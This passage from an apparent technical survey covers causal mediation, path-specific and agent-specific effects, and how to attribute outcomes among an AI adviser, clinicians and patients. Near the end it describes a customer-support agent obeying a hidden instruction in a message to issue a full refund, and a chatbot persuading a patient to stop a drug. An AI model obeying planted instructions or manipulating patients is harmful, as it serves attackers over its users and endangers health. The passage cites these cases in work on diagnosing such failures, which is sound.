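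Kilbertus and colleagues, in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), let the analyst declare some variables "resolving", meaning that influence passing through them is not discrimination. If choice of department is resolving, only the paths that avoid it count against the university. Nabi and Shpitser, in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2018), have the analyst mark certain paths as impermissible and then fit a model that keeps the effect along those paths within narrow limits. Chiappa, in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019), instead corrects each person's data, replacing values influenced by the unfair paths with the values they would have had if those paths had carried the reference value of the sensitive attribute. All three methods require someone to decide beforehand which variables or paths are acceptable.

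Choosing a department is a human decision, so the labels raise the same difficulty as the three messages. The path looks fair if women chose freely among the departments, but not if teachers had steered them away from some subjects. The arrow and the admission figures could be the same in both cases.

Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to this way of thinking in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She argues that race partly consists of the social treatment that a causal graph would show as its effects, so one can't change a person's race while leaving the rest of their life in place. She and Lily Hu make the corresponding argument about sex in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). If a tendency to apply to certain departments was part of what it meant to be a woman at a university in 1973, then the arrow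 from sex to department does not represent a cause and its effect, and changing an applicant's sex while holding her department fixed has no clear meaning. On their view, deciding what counts as discrimination requires a moral account of the social category, which a causal diagram can't replace.

The objection has less force against the hospital's calculations, because a recommendation is not a social category. A simulation suite can change what the screen shows without changing the clinician or the patient. But part of the objection still applies. Words on a screen count as medical advice partly because patients trust the hospital that displays them. An analyst who draws "the AI gives medical advice" as a cause and "the patient trusts the source" as its effect may have split one thing into two nodes.

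Defenders of labelled paths can accept that the labels are moral judgments. Any way of judging an admission or a death involves moral judgments, and a label on an arrow at least shows where one is made. Someone who thinks the selective message manipulated patients can change one label and see the count go from 0 to 30. A colleague who disagrees then knows they are arguing about that label, not the death rates.

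This defence works only if the analyst publishes the labels, and even then other judgments can stay hidden. Carroll and colleagues identify some of these judgments in methods that compare how a recommender system changes people's preferences with how those preferences would have shifted naturally. Someone has to decide whether "naturally" means with random posts, a competitor's system or no platform at all, and what to do if people would have become more polarized anyway. Someone also has to choose the delicate state, the parts of a person that the system should have no incentive to change.

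Carroll and colleagues suggest letting users make some of these judgments. A platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month and, after their preferences change, whether they approve of the change. Carroll and colleagues admit that this doesn't remove the value judgments, because platforms have a stake in some of the answers and it may be wrong to respect others. Asking for approval afterward has another weakness, since a person may approve of the change only because the system has changed him.

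## Checking whether data can answer the question

Once a hospital has chosen its reference action and decided which paths count, the effect it wants to measure has a definite value. The hospital may still be unable to work out that value from its records, however many patients they cover. An effect is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. If two causal models fit all the data and satisfy all the assumptions but give different effects, more data of the same kind won't show which effect is correct.

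### What the one-step formulas assume

The direct effect of recommending E instead of C was −0.08. The calculation took survival rates from patients for whom the AI recommended E and the override rate from patients for whom it recommended C:

$$P(Y_{E,H_C}=1)=\sum_h P(Y=1\mid A=E,H=h)\,P(H=h\mid A=C).$$

Here *h* is either "accept" or "override", and all the patients have the same recorded condition. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, lists the assumptions behind this formula. On the ward, they are:

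- Patients fare the same whether the AI and the clinician arrive at a recommendation and a decision themselves or an experimenter imposes them (consistency).
- The AI sometimes makes each recommendation, and the clinician sometimes accepts and sometimes overrides each one (positivity).
- No unmeasured variable influences both the recommendation and survival, or both the recommendation and the clinician's decision.
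- No unmeasured variable influences both her decision and survival.
- What she would decide on seeing C carries no information about how the patient would fare if the AI recommended E and somebody fixed her decision (cross-world independence).

A hospital can check positivity in its records. It can also randomize the recommendation, which rules out any common cause of the recommendation and another variable. But this does not help justify the last two assumptions, because the clinician still makes her own decisions.

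### Bedside signs that the record omits

Suppose half the patients look strong at the bedside and half look frail, and the record doesn't show which. D saves 80% of both groups. C and E each save 60% of strong patients and 40% of frail ones. When the AI recommends C, the clinician overrides it for 20% of each group. When it recommends E, she distrusts it and wants to give D, but she worries that D is hard on the body, so she switches all the strong patients to D and only 40% of the frail ones.

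Out of 1,000 patients for whom the AI recommends C, she accepts it for 400 strong and 400 frail ones, and half of those 800 survive. Out of 1,000 for whom it recommends E, she accepts it only for 300 frail ones, and 40% of them survive. The record contains the same numbers as before: overrides of 20% and 70%, and survival of 50% on C, 40% on E and 80% on D. The formula again gives a direct effect of −0.08, although E is no worse than C for either group and the true direct effect is zero. Survival is lower on E because all the patients left on it were frail, while half of those left on C were strong. The true mediated effect is +0.12, not +0.15.

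The total effect still comes out at +0.12, because estimating it requires only a fair comparison between the two recommendations. A hospital could safely use these records to choose between recommending C and recommending E, but not to decide whether to let the AI act alone, because E would look ten percentage points deadlier than C.

Recording the bedside signs would remove the hidden common cause, but it would also reveal that positivity fails, because no strong patient on this ward receives E. The record therefore contains no data on how strong patients do on E. The hospital would need evidence from elsewhere, such as a ward where clinicians trust E more.

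### Two wards that no experiment can tell apart

The direct effect may not be identifiable even without a hidden common cause of the ordinary kind. In two hypothetical wards, independent fair coin flips determine what the clinician would do on seeing C and what she would do on seeing E. If the AI recommends C, another fair coin flip determines whether the patient survives, whatever the clinician does.

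On the first ward, a fair coin flip also determines survival when the AI recommends E. On the second, a patient for whom the AI recommends E survives if and only if her actual decision matches the one she would have made if she had seen C.

| What happens | Survival, first ward | Survival, second ward |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommends C | 50% | 50% |
| The AI recommends E and she decides | 50% | 50% |
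| The AI recommends E and an experimenter makes her accept | 50% | 50% |
| The AI recommends E and an experimenter makes her override | 50% | 50% |
| The AI recommends E and she acts as she would have on seeing C | 50% | 100% |

On the second ward, if an experimenter makes her override E, her decision matches what she would have done on seeing C for half the patients. The same is true when she decides for herself, because the two coins match half the time. Every experiment that sets the recommendation, her decision or both therefore gives the same results on the two wards. But the direct effect, which depends on the last row, is 0 on the first ward and 0.5 on the second.

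An unrecorded symptom could explain the second ward. Suppose half the patients have a faint rash. When the AI recommends C, she overrides it for the patients with the rash. When it recommends E, she is too worried about E to notice the rash, and her decision is effectively random. After a recommendation of E, patients with the rash survive only if she overrides it, and patients without the rash survive only if she accepts it. The rash therefore influences her decision only when the AI recommends C, and survival only when it recommends E, so there is no sign of a common cause among the patients who got either recommendation, taken separately.

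Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe a medical case with this structure. They ask how much of the effect of knee replacement on quality of life runs through faster walking. They imagine a gene that slows walking by damaging the natural knee joint and also makes surgical scars heal badly. Without surgery the gene affects walking, and with surgery it affects quality of life through scarring. In simulations based on this case, with a yes-or-no outcome and medically plausible settings, the standard formula was wrong by at most 0.04, but in the worst case the error was almost 70% of the direct effect.

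A structural causal model with independent noise terms rules out the second ward, because the rash there is part of the noise in both the clinician's decision and the patient's survival. Analysts who draw the graph and assume independent noise are therefore making a claim that no experiment on those variables could refute. They need a reason to believe it, such as knowing what clinicians look at when they read each recommendation.

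### The recanting witness

Even with independent noise, data can't identify the effect along every set of paths. The earlier example isolated the effect of a nurse's warning by having the clinician hear the nurse's reaction to E while the nurse watched the patient as she would have under C.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give a test that needs only the graph. Let *g* be the set of arrows that carry the new recommendation. A variable *R*, other than the recommendation itself, is a recanting witness if three things are true:

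- A path made of arrows in *g* leads from the recommendation to *R*.
- A path made of arrows in *g* leads from *R* to the outcome.
- Another path leads from *R* to the outcome and is not in *g*.

If there is a recanting witness, even every possible experiment on the variables in the graph would not identify the effect. Those experiments do identify it when there is no recanting witness and the noise terms are independent. The name refers to a witness who changes her story, because *R* behaves along one path as if the AI had recommended E and along the other as if it had recommended C.

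The nurse is a recanting witness when we isolate the effect that runs through her warning. Avin and colleagues prove their result with a pair of models, which we can adapt to the ward. In both, the clinician overrides the AI exactly when the nurse warns her. A patient survives if the clinician overrides or the nurse watches closely, and otherwise has an even chance of surviving. Recommendation E alarms the nurse in two thirds of cases, and recommendation C in one third. In the first model, each case alarms her under exactly one of the two recommendations. In the second, a third of cases alarm her under both, a third only under E and a third under neither.

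If the AI recommends C, survival is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3 in both models. The models differ if the clinician hears the nurse's reaction to E while the nurse watches as she would under C. In the first model, each patient gets either the override or the close watching, so everyone survives and the effect of the warning is 1/3. In the second, a third of patients get neither, so survival is 5/6 and the effect is 1/6. The size of the effect depends on how often the same case would alarm the nurse under both recommendations, and nobody can observe her reaction to both in the same case.

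The effect of everything the nurse does, by contrast, passes the test. Her warning and her watching both follow her reaction to E, while the clinician's own screen and the treatment she can accept stay at C. All the arrows outside *g* start at the recommendation, so only the nurse's reaction to E matters. Survival is 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6 in both models, and the effect is 1/6. Avin and colleagues show that every path-specific effect that passes the test is equivalent to one in which only arrows leaving the action are blocked.

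Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause headaches and pneumonia. The headaches affect survival only through the painkillers patients take for them. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. Researchers can therefore work out what AZT would do if patients took the painkillers they would have taken without AZT. They can't do the same for antibiotics, because pneumonia is a recanting witness.

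The nurse also makes the clinician's ordinary direct effect unidentifiable, even if the data record everything the nurse does. That effect combines the decision the clinician would make under C, including the influence of any warning she would have heard, with the way the nurse would watch the patient under E. Analysts should therefore check whether the recommendation changes anything that then influences both the clinician and the patient.

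Farquhar and colleagues cite this theorem when they claim that experiments can't identify their path-specific effects beyond a single time step. They state it backwards, saying the effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is no recanting witness. Their conclusion is still right, because they name a recanting witness in their own graph.

### What the remedies measure

An analyst whose data can't identify an effect can add an assumption, accept a less precise answer, run a different experiment or measure something else.

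| Remedy | What it assumes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | No ordinary hidden common causes | The range in which the direct effect must lie |
| Sensitivity analysis | A plausible limit on the hidden differences | The direct effect for each size of hidden difference |
| Interventional effects | Any common cause of decision and outcome is on record, even if the recommendation affects it | The effect of handing out decisions at random |
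| Separable effects | The recommendation has parts that work along different routes | The effect of changing one part |
| Crossover experiment | The first trial of a case leaves no trace on the second | The direct effect itself |

**Bounds.** On the original ward, the clinician would accept C for 800 of every 1,000 patients and override it for the other 200. If she accepted E for everyone, 400 would survive, and if she overrode it for everyone, 800 would. Nobody knows how these groups overlap. At best, all 400 who would survive on E are among the patients for whom she would accept C, and the 200 for whom she would override it all survive on D, so 600 survive. At worst, all 600 who would die on E are among the patients for whom she would accept C, and the 200 for whom she would override it all die on D, so only 200 survive. The survival rate is therefore between 0.20 and 0.60. It is 0.56 under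 C, so the direct effect is between −0.36 and +0.04.

Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting this calculation whenever possible. It shows how much of the −0.08 comes from the data and how much from assuming cross-world independence. Here the data alone don't establish that E is harmful. For the two coin-flip wards, the bounds run from −0.5 to +0.5, and the second ward is at the upper limit.

**Sensitivity analysis.** The bounds allow for overlaps that no clinician would believe, so a reviewer may prefer to ask how large a hidden difference would change the conclusion. Suppose patients whose clinician would accept C survive on E at a rate of 0.4 + δ instead of 0.4, while D still saves 80%. The direct effect is then

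$$0.8(0.4+\delta)+0.2(0.8)-0.56=-0.08+0.8\,\delta,$$

which reaches zero when δ is 0.10. In the example of the bedside signs, δ was exactly 0.10. Half the patients whose clinician would accept C were strong and half were frail, so 50% of them would have survived on E, not the recorded 40%. The reviewer still has to judge whether ten percentage points is plausible, but a doctor can answer that more easily than a question about cross-world independence.

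**Interventional effects.** Instead of giving each patient the decision his own clinician would have made on seeing C, we can give him one drawn at random from all the decisions clinicians make on seeing C. Identifying the resulting effect doesn't require cross-world independence, and it remains possible with a recanting witness such as the nurse, provided the record includes her reactions. The interventional direct effect is zero on both coin-flip wards. It doesn't distinguish them because a random decision matches the one the patient's own clinician would have made on seeing C only half the time.

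Miles objects that interventional mediated effects can be nonzero when there is no mediation. Suppose that for half the patients, the clinician always accepts C and always overrides E, but her decision doesn't affect their survival. For the other half, she overrides at random half the time, whatever the AI recommends, and they survive if and only if she overrides. Changing the recommendation never saves anyone by changing her decision. But switching from C to E raises the overall share of overrides from 25% to 75%, and the interventional effect is calculated by assigning decisions to all patients at random in those proportions. Survival in the second half therefore rises by 50 points, which makes the interventional mediated effect +0.25 across all patients.

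If the record showed beforehand which half each patient belonged to, the analyst could analyze the halves separately and get zero. In Miles's proof, the difference between the halves shows up in the data only through a variable that the treatment has already affected, and drawing decisions separately for each value of that variable doesn't solve the problem. Miles quotes VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen's argument that a complete lack of overlap between the two groups would be extremely unusual, and replies that ruling it out requires an added assumption. Even with some overlap, the interventional effect can have the wrong sign when every individual effect points the same way.

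Whether this matters depends on the question. A hospital that plans to raise its override rate without telling clinicians which patients to choose needs something close to the interventional effect, but a reviewer who wants to know whether the AI's advice harmed anyone through the clinician needs a different quantity.

Considering only some of the paths requires a further assumption, even here. Dolmatov and colleagues, who base treatment rules on interventional effects, have to assume that the treatment's effect along the remaining paths does not depend on what the excluded mediator would have been under the reference treatment. They consider this assumption suitable when that mediator has little association with the others. It would therefore not suit a case where the mediators are the responses of a nurse and a clinician who talk to each other all day.

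**Separable effects.** Robins proposes splitting the treatment, which here means setting the screen and the infusion pump separately. A simulated trial with C on the screen and E in the pump would distinguish the two coin-flip wards, because survival would be 50% on the first and 100% on the second. In the old records, the screen and the pump always agreed, so someone working only from those records has to assume that patients with the same pump setting and the same decision fare alike whatever the screen showed. That assumption is false on the second ward, but a future trial could reveal the mistake.

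This approach also has a problem if the nurse reads the screen. Changing the screen then changes both her warning and her watching, so the result is no longer the effect that runs through the clinician. The analyst can give the nurse a separate screen, but *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) argues that such splits change the original causal question.

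**New experiments.** *Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) proposes several ways to study mediated effects by manipulating the mediator. In the parallel design, researchers randomize the treatment in two groups, let one group respond freely, and randomize the response in the other. This identifies the direct and mediated effects if, for each person, the treatment's direct effect is the same whatever the response, and otherwise gives only bounds. The condition fails on the ward because E does harm when the clinician accepts it and none when she overrides it.

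Their crossover design comes closest to observing a nested counterfactual. Researchers first show the clinician C and note her decision. They then repeat the case with E and impose the decision she made the first time. The first round must not affect the second, which is feasible with a mannequin that software can reset to the same state, but not with a sepsis patient. The clinician's memory of the case doesn't matter, because she makes no decision in the second round. Where researchers can't impose a response, they can encourage it, but the results then apply only to people whose response the encouragement changes.

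Researchers can do all of this in a simulation suite, but the results are then about simulated patients. If those patients respond to E differently from real ones, the estimated effect will be wrong for real patients, however precise it is.

### Three studies and what they could identify

*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem through its choice of question. It analyses a trial covering 1,891 criminal cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly chosen cases, the judge saw recommendations from a risk-assessment algorithm before deciding whether to require cash bail. The paper assumes that showing the judge a recommendation could affect what an arrested person did next only by changing the judge's decision, so the graph has no direct arrow from the recommendation to the person's later behaviour.

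A difficulty remains, because if the judge requires cash bail, nobody sees how that person would have behaved without it. Call a decision a false alarm if the judge requires bail from somebody who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. With $Y_0$ = 1 if a person would have caused trouble without bail, and *D* = 1 if the judge requires it,

$$P(D=1,Y_0=0)=P(Y_0=0)-P(D=0,Y_0=0).$$

The records show the last term but not the one before it. But because the trial was randomized, the unknown term is the same with and without the algorithm, so it cancels when we subtract one false-alarm rate from the other. The trial therefore identifies how much the advice changed the judge's error rate, but not the error rate itself. The researchers found no significant improvement. They could calculate only bounds for the algorithm deciding alone, because it would have released some people from whom the judge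 required bail. They still conclude that it would have made worse decisions than the judge.

Zhang and colleagues used hospital records, not a randomized trial, to study pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen and tend to overestimate it in patients with dark skin. They wanted to estimate the effect of race on mechanical ventilation that runs through oxygen readings, separately from the effect that runs through other measurements taken after admission, such as blood tests and vital signs. Their data covered 37,222 intensive care admissions from hospitals across the United States and 4,897 from a hospital in Boston.

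| Effect through oxygen measurements, Black compared with White patients | US hospitals | Boston hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients ventilated | −0.21 percentage points (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 percentage points (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Length of ventilation | +2.3 hours (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 hours (6.9 to 7.9) |

The ranges are narrow 95% confidence intervals, but they cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients. If the oxygen readings and the other measurements have a hidden common cause, the effect is not identifiable, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. An unrecorded lung problem could easily be such a cause, since it would lower a patient's oxygen and also change his breathing rate and blood tests.

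The mediator includes the patient's true blood oxygen as well as the device's reading and the gap between them, so some of the extra 7.4 hours may reflect how ill patients were rather than the device's error. The estimated disparity also depended on the choice of paths. When the researchers left out the other measurements, as earlier work had done, it grew and in places changed direction.

Overman and colleagues study online platforms where the data don't show which accounts are human. To estimate effects on humans and AI accounts separately without identifying either, they assume that a classifier gives each account a probability of being human, and they compare groups of accounts with different average probabilities. Suppose a randomized treatment directly raises engagement by 0.46 among accounts that are 90% human and by 0.22 among accounts that are 30% human. The human share differs by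 0.6 and the effect by 0.24, so the effect on a human must be 0.24/0.6 = 0.4 larger than on an AI account. The effect is therefore 0.5 for humans and 0.1 for AI accounts.

The full method also estimates how engagement spreads between accounts from one round to the next, and projects what would happen to humans if every account received the treatment or none did. It assumes that the classifier's probabilities are right on average within each group. It also assumes that humans respond the same way on average, whatever probability the classifier gives them. A platform has reason to doubt the second assumption if the humans its classifier mistakes for bots are, for example, people who post all day and ignore everyone else.

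The method identifies the total effect on humans, including any effect that reaches them through AI accounts. A platform could use it to learn whether a policy was good for its human users, but not how much of the benefit depended on how the AI accounts reacted.

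## Many rounds and several decision-makers

So far the AI has recommended one treatment and the clinician has responded once. But a patient with sepsis needs a series of decisions, and each one changes his condition before the AI and the clinician assess him next. The AI's morning recommendation can therefore affect what the clinician does in the evening even if she never reads it, for example by making the patient visibly worse.

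### How ordinary path-specific effects go wrong

Suppose a clinician never looks at the AI's recommendations. She takes over if the patient is critical and otherwise lets the AI's treatment go ahead. The AI recommends treatment C in the morning. The patient is stable in the evening, the AI recommends C again, and he dies overnight. If the AI had recommended E in the morning, he would have been critical by the evening, and she would have taken over, given him D and saved him.

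That rescue runs through the clinician, but an ordinary path-specific effect can miss it. To isolate her part, an analyst might hold the AI's evening recommendation at C and block the arrow from the morning recommendation to the patient's evening condition, so the change to E can affect the patient only through her morning decision. That decision doesn't depend on the recommendation, so the patient is still stable in the evening, she leaves him to the AI, and he dies. The effect is zero, and Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that it is always zero for a clinician like this one.

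If the analyst reopens the blocked arrow, the calculation includes the rescue but introduces a different error. Suppose a clinician accepts every recommendation, and in the alternative scenario the AI recommends D in the morning. With the arrow open, the patient receives D and is cured. The calculation then counts the whole improvement as an effect through the clinician, although she would have accepted whatever the AI recommended.

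Both calculations also have the clinician respond to an evening recommendation of C. They therefore leave out the possibility that, after E in the morning, the AI would have recommended something so strange in the evening that she would have taken over for that reason alone.

### Three versions of events

Triantafyllou and colleagues' solution is the agent-specific effect, the part of an action's effect that passes through the later actions of chosen agents. It requires three versions of events, which they call worlds:

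- In the alternative world, the AI recommends E in the morning and everyone responds as they would.
- In the actual world, the AI recommends C in the morning.
- In the mixed world, the AI recommends C in the morning, the chosen agents act as they would in the alternative world, and all other agents act as they did in the actual world. The patient's condition depends on the treatment he then gets.

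The effect is the outcome in the mixed world minus the outcome in the actual world. For the clinician who watches only the patient, the three worlds are:

| | Alternative | Actual | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, morning | E | C | C |
| Clinician, morning | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Patient, evening | critical | stable | stable |
| AI, evening | E | C | C |
| Clinician, evening | gives D | accepts | gives D |
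| Patient, next day | alive | dead | alive |

The patient lives in the mixed world, so the clinician-specific effect is +1. In symbols, let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be the AI's morning and evening recommendations, $H_0$ and $H_1$ the clinician's decisions, and $\tau$ the record of what happened. The effect is

$$P(Y_{A_0=C,\;H_0=H_{0,E},\;A_1=C,\;H_1=H_{1,E}}=1\mid\tau)-P(Y=1\mid\tau),$$

where $H_{1,E}$ is what she would have done in the evening if the AI had recommended E in the morning and had then chosen its evening recommendation freely. For a patient who died, the second term is 0.

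The definition also correctly gives an effect of zero for the clinician who accepts everything. She makes the same decisions after D as after C, so the mixed world is identical to the actual one. With only one round, the agent-specific effect is the mediated effect calculated earlier, which was +0.15 on the ward.

An ordinary path-specific effect compares only two worlds, so it can't generally reproduce this result, whichever arrows the analyst chooses. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that an extended version can do so if the analyst also marks a second set of arrows that always carry the reference values.

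In the mixed world, however, the clinician's action can be a poor fit for the patient's condition. In the table, she gives D to a stable patient because she would have given it to a critical one. If D helped only critical patients, the stable patient would die in the mixed world, and the clinician-specific effect would be zero even though her taking over would have saved him after E. The same interaction produced the missing 0.05 on the ward, and it has more chances to occur when there are more rounds.

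### Replaying a case

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove, using the recanting-witness test, that data can't identify an agent-specific effect when the outcome comes more than one step after the action. Experiments don't help. They therefore add an assumption about the noise, described below, which allows them to estimate the effect for a recorded case as follows:

1. Draw a set of noise values that could have produced the record.
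2. Replay the case with the same noise but with the AI recommending E, and note what every agent does.
3. Run the case again with the same noise and the original recommendation of C. Give the chosen agents their actions from the replay and the other agents their actions from the record.
4. Note whether the patient survives.

The analyst repeats this many times, 100 in the paper's experiments. If the patient died but survives in 60 of the 100 final runs, the estimated effect is 0.60.

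The assumption is called noise monotonicity. The analyst orders each variable's possible values and assumes that, for any fixed values of its direct causes, a higher noise value never leads to a lower value of the variable. For survival on the ward, this means each patient has a single strength score, spread evenly from 0 to 1 across patients. The survival rates of 50% on C, 40% on E and 80% on D then imply that a patient dies on C if the score is below 0.5, on E if it is below 0.6 and on D if it is below 0.2.

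A patient who died on C had a score below 0.5, so he would certainly have died on E, and the chance that D would have saved him is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The survival rates alone would only show that E would have saved him with a chance between 0 and 0.8, and D with a chance between 0.6 and 1.

Noise monotonicity is plausible for survival, where it is the earlier assumption that a better treatment saves everyone a worse one would save. It is harder to defend for variables with no natural order. Suppose that after C the clinician gives half of her patients antibiotics and half vasopressors, and after E she gives half vasopressors and half ventilation. She gave this patient vasopressors after C. If the order is antibiotics, vasopressors, ventilation, then he was in the upper half of the noise distribution, and after E she would certainly have ventilated him. If the order is vasopressors, antibiotics,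 ventilation, then he was in the lower half, and she would certainly have given him vasopressors again.

Hospital records cannot show which order is right. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that for any pattern of states and actions, and any choice of orders, some noise-monotonic model fits the pattern exactly. So the assumption limits only what patients and clinicians would have done in cases that never happened. The method also assumes that the noise terms are independent, which fails if the clinician keeps reacting to an unrecorded bedside sign.

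### Tests with simulated clinicians

Both the patient and the clinician in the sepsis experiments are simulated. The patient has four vital signs and, in a fifth of cases, diabetes. In each of up to 20 rounds, the AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation, and the clinician either accepts it or chooses another. The researchers computed treatment policies for both the AI and the clinician in the simulator. To create disagreements between them, they trained the AI on a modified version in which antibiotics worked better, and vasopressors worse, than in the original.

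In Triantafyllou and colleagues' model, a single number, the clinician's trust in the AI, determines how likely she is to override it in any state. She is therefore no more suspicious of bad advice than of good advice, unlike the physicians in the mock ward round. The AI influences her mainly by changing the condition of the patient she sees later.

The researchers collected 100 failed treatments at each level of trust and tried every other action that either agent could have taken. They kept the 9,197 alternatives that had a total effect of at least 0.8. For a patient who died, this means the alternative had at least an 80% chance of preventing death at that moment, but the patient might still not have recovered.

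The earlier figure, that close to 40% of the AI's alternatives had a large effect through the clinician, is for a trust level of 0.6. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose, reaching zero at full trust, when the clinician never overrode the AI. The path-specific calculation, which left the arrow to the patient's condition open, still gave a positive effect at full trust.

The zero at full trust follows from the definition, so it confirms that the method works as intended but isn't a finding about sepsis care. The 40% is more informative, although it applies only to alternatives the researchers selected for their large total effects. Triantafyllou and colleagues also suggest that the scores could reveal how much a clinician trusts an AI, but a hospital could learn that more easily by counting how often the clinician overrides it.

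They couldn't check these estimates against the truth, because the simulator specifies only how likely each change in the patient's state is, not what would have happened to the same patient otherwise. They repeated the analysis with five other randomly chosen sets of orders and found similar averages. But averages can stay stable while the estimates for individual patients change, and a reviewer investigating a death needs the estimate for that particular patient.

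The researchers ran a stricter test in a second environment, where they knew the true model. Six agents move through a small network for four steps and succeed if two of them finish at each of its three end points. At most points, each agent follows a shared rule but sometimes moves at random, from 5% of the time for the first agent to 30% for the sixth. From 500 failures, the researchers took 854 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.75. They calculated the correct agent-specific effect for every possible group of other agents, then estimated it again with deliberate mistakes.

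Misjudging how often each agent moves at random, by up to five percentage points, made the estimates only a little worse. Putting the possible moves in the wrong order could make them much worse, except when the order was the exact reverse of the correct one. The error was then fairly small, as expected, because an order and its reverse imply the same counterfactual probabilities, so any remaining error should come from sampling. The network test is better evidence about the assumption than the sepsis test, and it suggests that an analyst who has to guess the order should not rely much on the result.

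### Splitting an effect between the agents and the patient

Triantafyllou and colleagues later divided an action's total effect into two parts in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2025). One part runs through all later actions, by both the AI and the clinician, and the other runs through the patient's state.

In the failed treatment mentioned at the start, the clinician accepted antibiotics with ventilation at step 10, when she could have given antibiotics with vasopressors. To find the agents' part of the effect, the researchers keep ventilation at step 10 but have the AI and the clinician act from then on as they would have acted after vasopressors, which gives a chance of success of about 0.374. Changing the step-10 treatment as well raises the chance to the 0.82 given earlier. The difference, about 0.446, is the part that runs through the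 patient's state.

This is the response-first split used for the ward, so the 0.446 includes any interaction. It is the effect vasopressors add once the later decisions have already changed, and that effect might have been larger or smaller if those decisions had stayed the same. Any objection to using this split on a ward with one decision also applies here.

The agents' part also has to be divided between the clinician and the AI. Their separate agent-specific effects don't generally add up to the joint effect. In a test on 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments, the discrepancy was as large as 95%. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, the averaging rule that earlier divided an effect between two routes. If $e_{H}$ is the effect through the clinician alone, $e_{A}$ the effect through the AI alone and $e_{HA}$ the effect through both, her share is

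$$\tfrac12\big[e_{H}+(e_{HA}-e_{A})\big].$$

The clinician's share of the joint effect is the average of what her responses add when the AI's later actions stay as recorded and what they add when those actions change too. The shares sum to the joint effect. An agent whose responses add nothing in either case gets a share of zero, and two agents who contribute equally get equal shares. In the sepsis case, the AI's later responses account for about 27% of the total effect and the clinician's for about 19%.

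A different rule divides the state's part among time steps. Each step's share depends on how much knowing the noise at that step would reduce uncertainty about this part. In the sepsis case, nearly all of the state's part goes to the patient's state at step 13, three steps after the decision. A reviewer can use this to decide which moment to investigate, but the shares measure where the prediction was uncertain. If the patient's body and both agents were perfectly predictable, the rule would assign nothing to any step, however much harm the treatment did.

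### An adviser with a share of zero

Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested the decomposition on a team made up of two software actors and a planner, which is a Llama 2 language model. The actors collect objects in a grid and deliver them, following the planner's instructions. Both are instructed to pick up a pink object, but the researchers make the second actor pick up a green one instead. The planner then directs it to the green delivery point. In one replay, the team's reward rises from 183.2 to 199.

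Here the researchers could calculate the true effects, and their estimates matched these to within the standard error. They attributed all of the agents' part of the effect to the second actor. They attributed none to the first actor, which doesn't respond to the change, and none to the planner, even though it did respond and its new instruction sent the second actor to the green delivery point. When the researchers changed the planner's instruction instead of the actor's choice, the total effect was the same, but all of it ran through the second actor's responses.

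The planner's part is zero because of how the method measures it. The researchers change the planner's later instructions but keep the actors' actions as they were, and instructions that nobody acts on don't move any objects. The sepsis AI avoids this only because its recommendation becomes the treatment unless the clinician overrides it.

A chatbot that can only talk is in the same position as the planner. If it sends ten messages persuading a patient to stop taking a drug, the effect of changing the first message runs entirely through what the patient does, and none of it is attributed to the nine later messages. This is a serious weakness for studying manipulation. An investigator could avoid it by treating all ten messages as one act, or by first measuring how the later messages changed the patient's decisions and then how those decisions affected him.

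*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes an approach closer to the second of these. It breaks a conversation between language-model agents into separate points and traces which earlier points support which later ones. It then divides credit among the agents with a version of the Shapley value. To check a link, it reruns the agent that made the later point with the supporting content removed and everything else unchanged. An agent that only talks can get credit this way for shaping the conversation, but not for anything that happens outside it.

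### Replaying language-model agents

An AI agent is easier to replay than a clinician. An analyst can't rerun a clinician's morning with the same thoughts and a different screen, and so has to infer the noise in her decisions. With software, the analyst can sometimes record the noise. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, found that a language model running by itself on a local machine with a fixed random seed replays exactly. Models that companies host on shared servers vary from run to run, even with their randomness setting at zero.

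Shah's method is used to find the step that caused an agent's failure. In one of his examples, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The method keeps everything before a given step as recorded, has the model choose that step again, and lets the agent continue to the end. Repeating this many times shows how often a fresh choice at that step would have avoided the refund.

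But choosing one step again also means choosing all the later ones again. Looking up the order can then seem to have caused the refund only because the agent gets another chance to decide against the refund afterwards. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a fresh choice still makes a clear difference. Replaying with the same noise, as Triantafyllou and colleagues do, would avoid the problem, because changing an irrelevant step would then leave the later choices unchanged. Shah accepts that isolating a step's direct effect requires this shared randomness, but leaves it for later work because it is hard to arrange once two conversations have diverged.

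So far he has validated the method only on invented models with known answers. In one, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. The method gave the steps Shapley shares of 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to very close to the correct total of 0.91.

*CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several corrections to a step in a failed run, and reruns everything after that step. The step gets the top score for responsibility if even one correction turns the failure into a success, so the score depends on how many corrections the analyst tries. A step can also get a high score because the agent could have made up for an earlier mistake there, much as a clinician can rescue a patient from bad advice. Such a step is a good place to add a safeguard, but the original fault may lie elsewhere.

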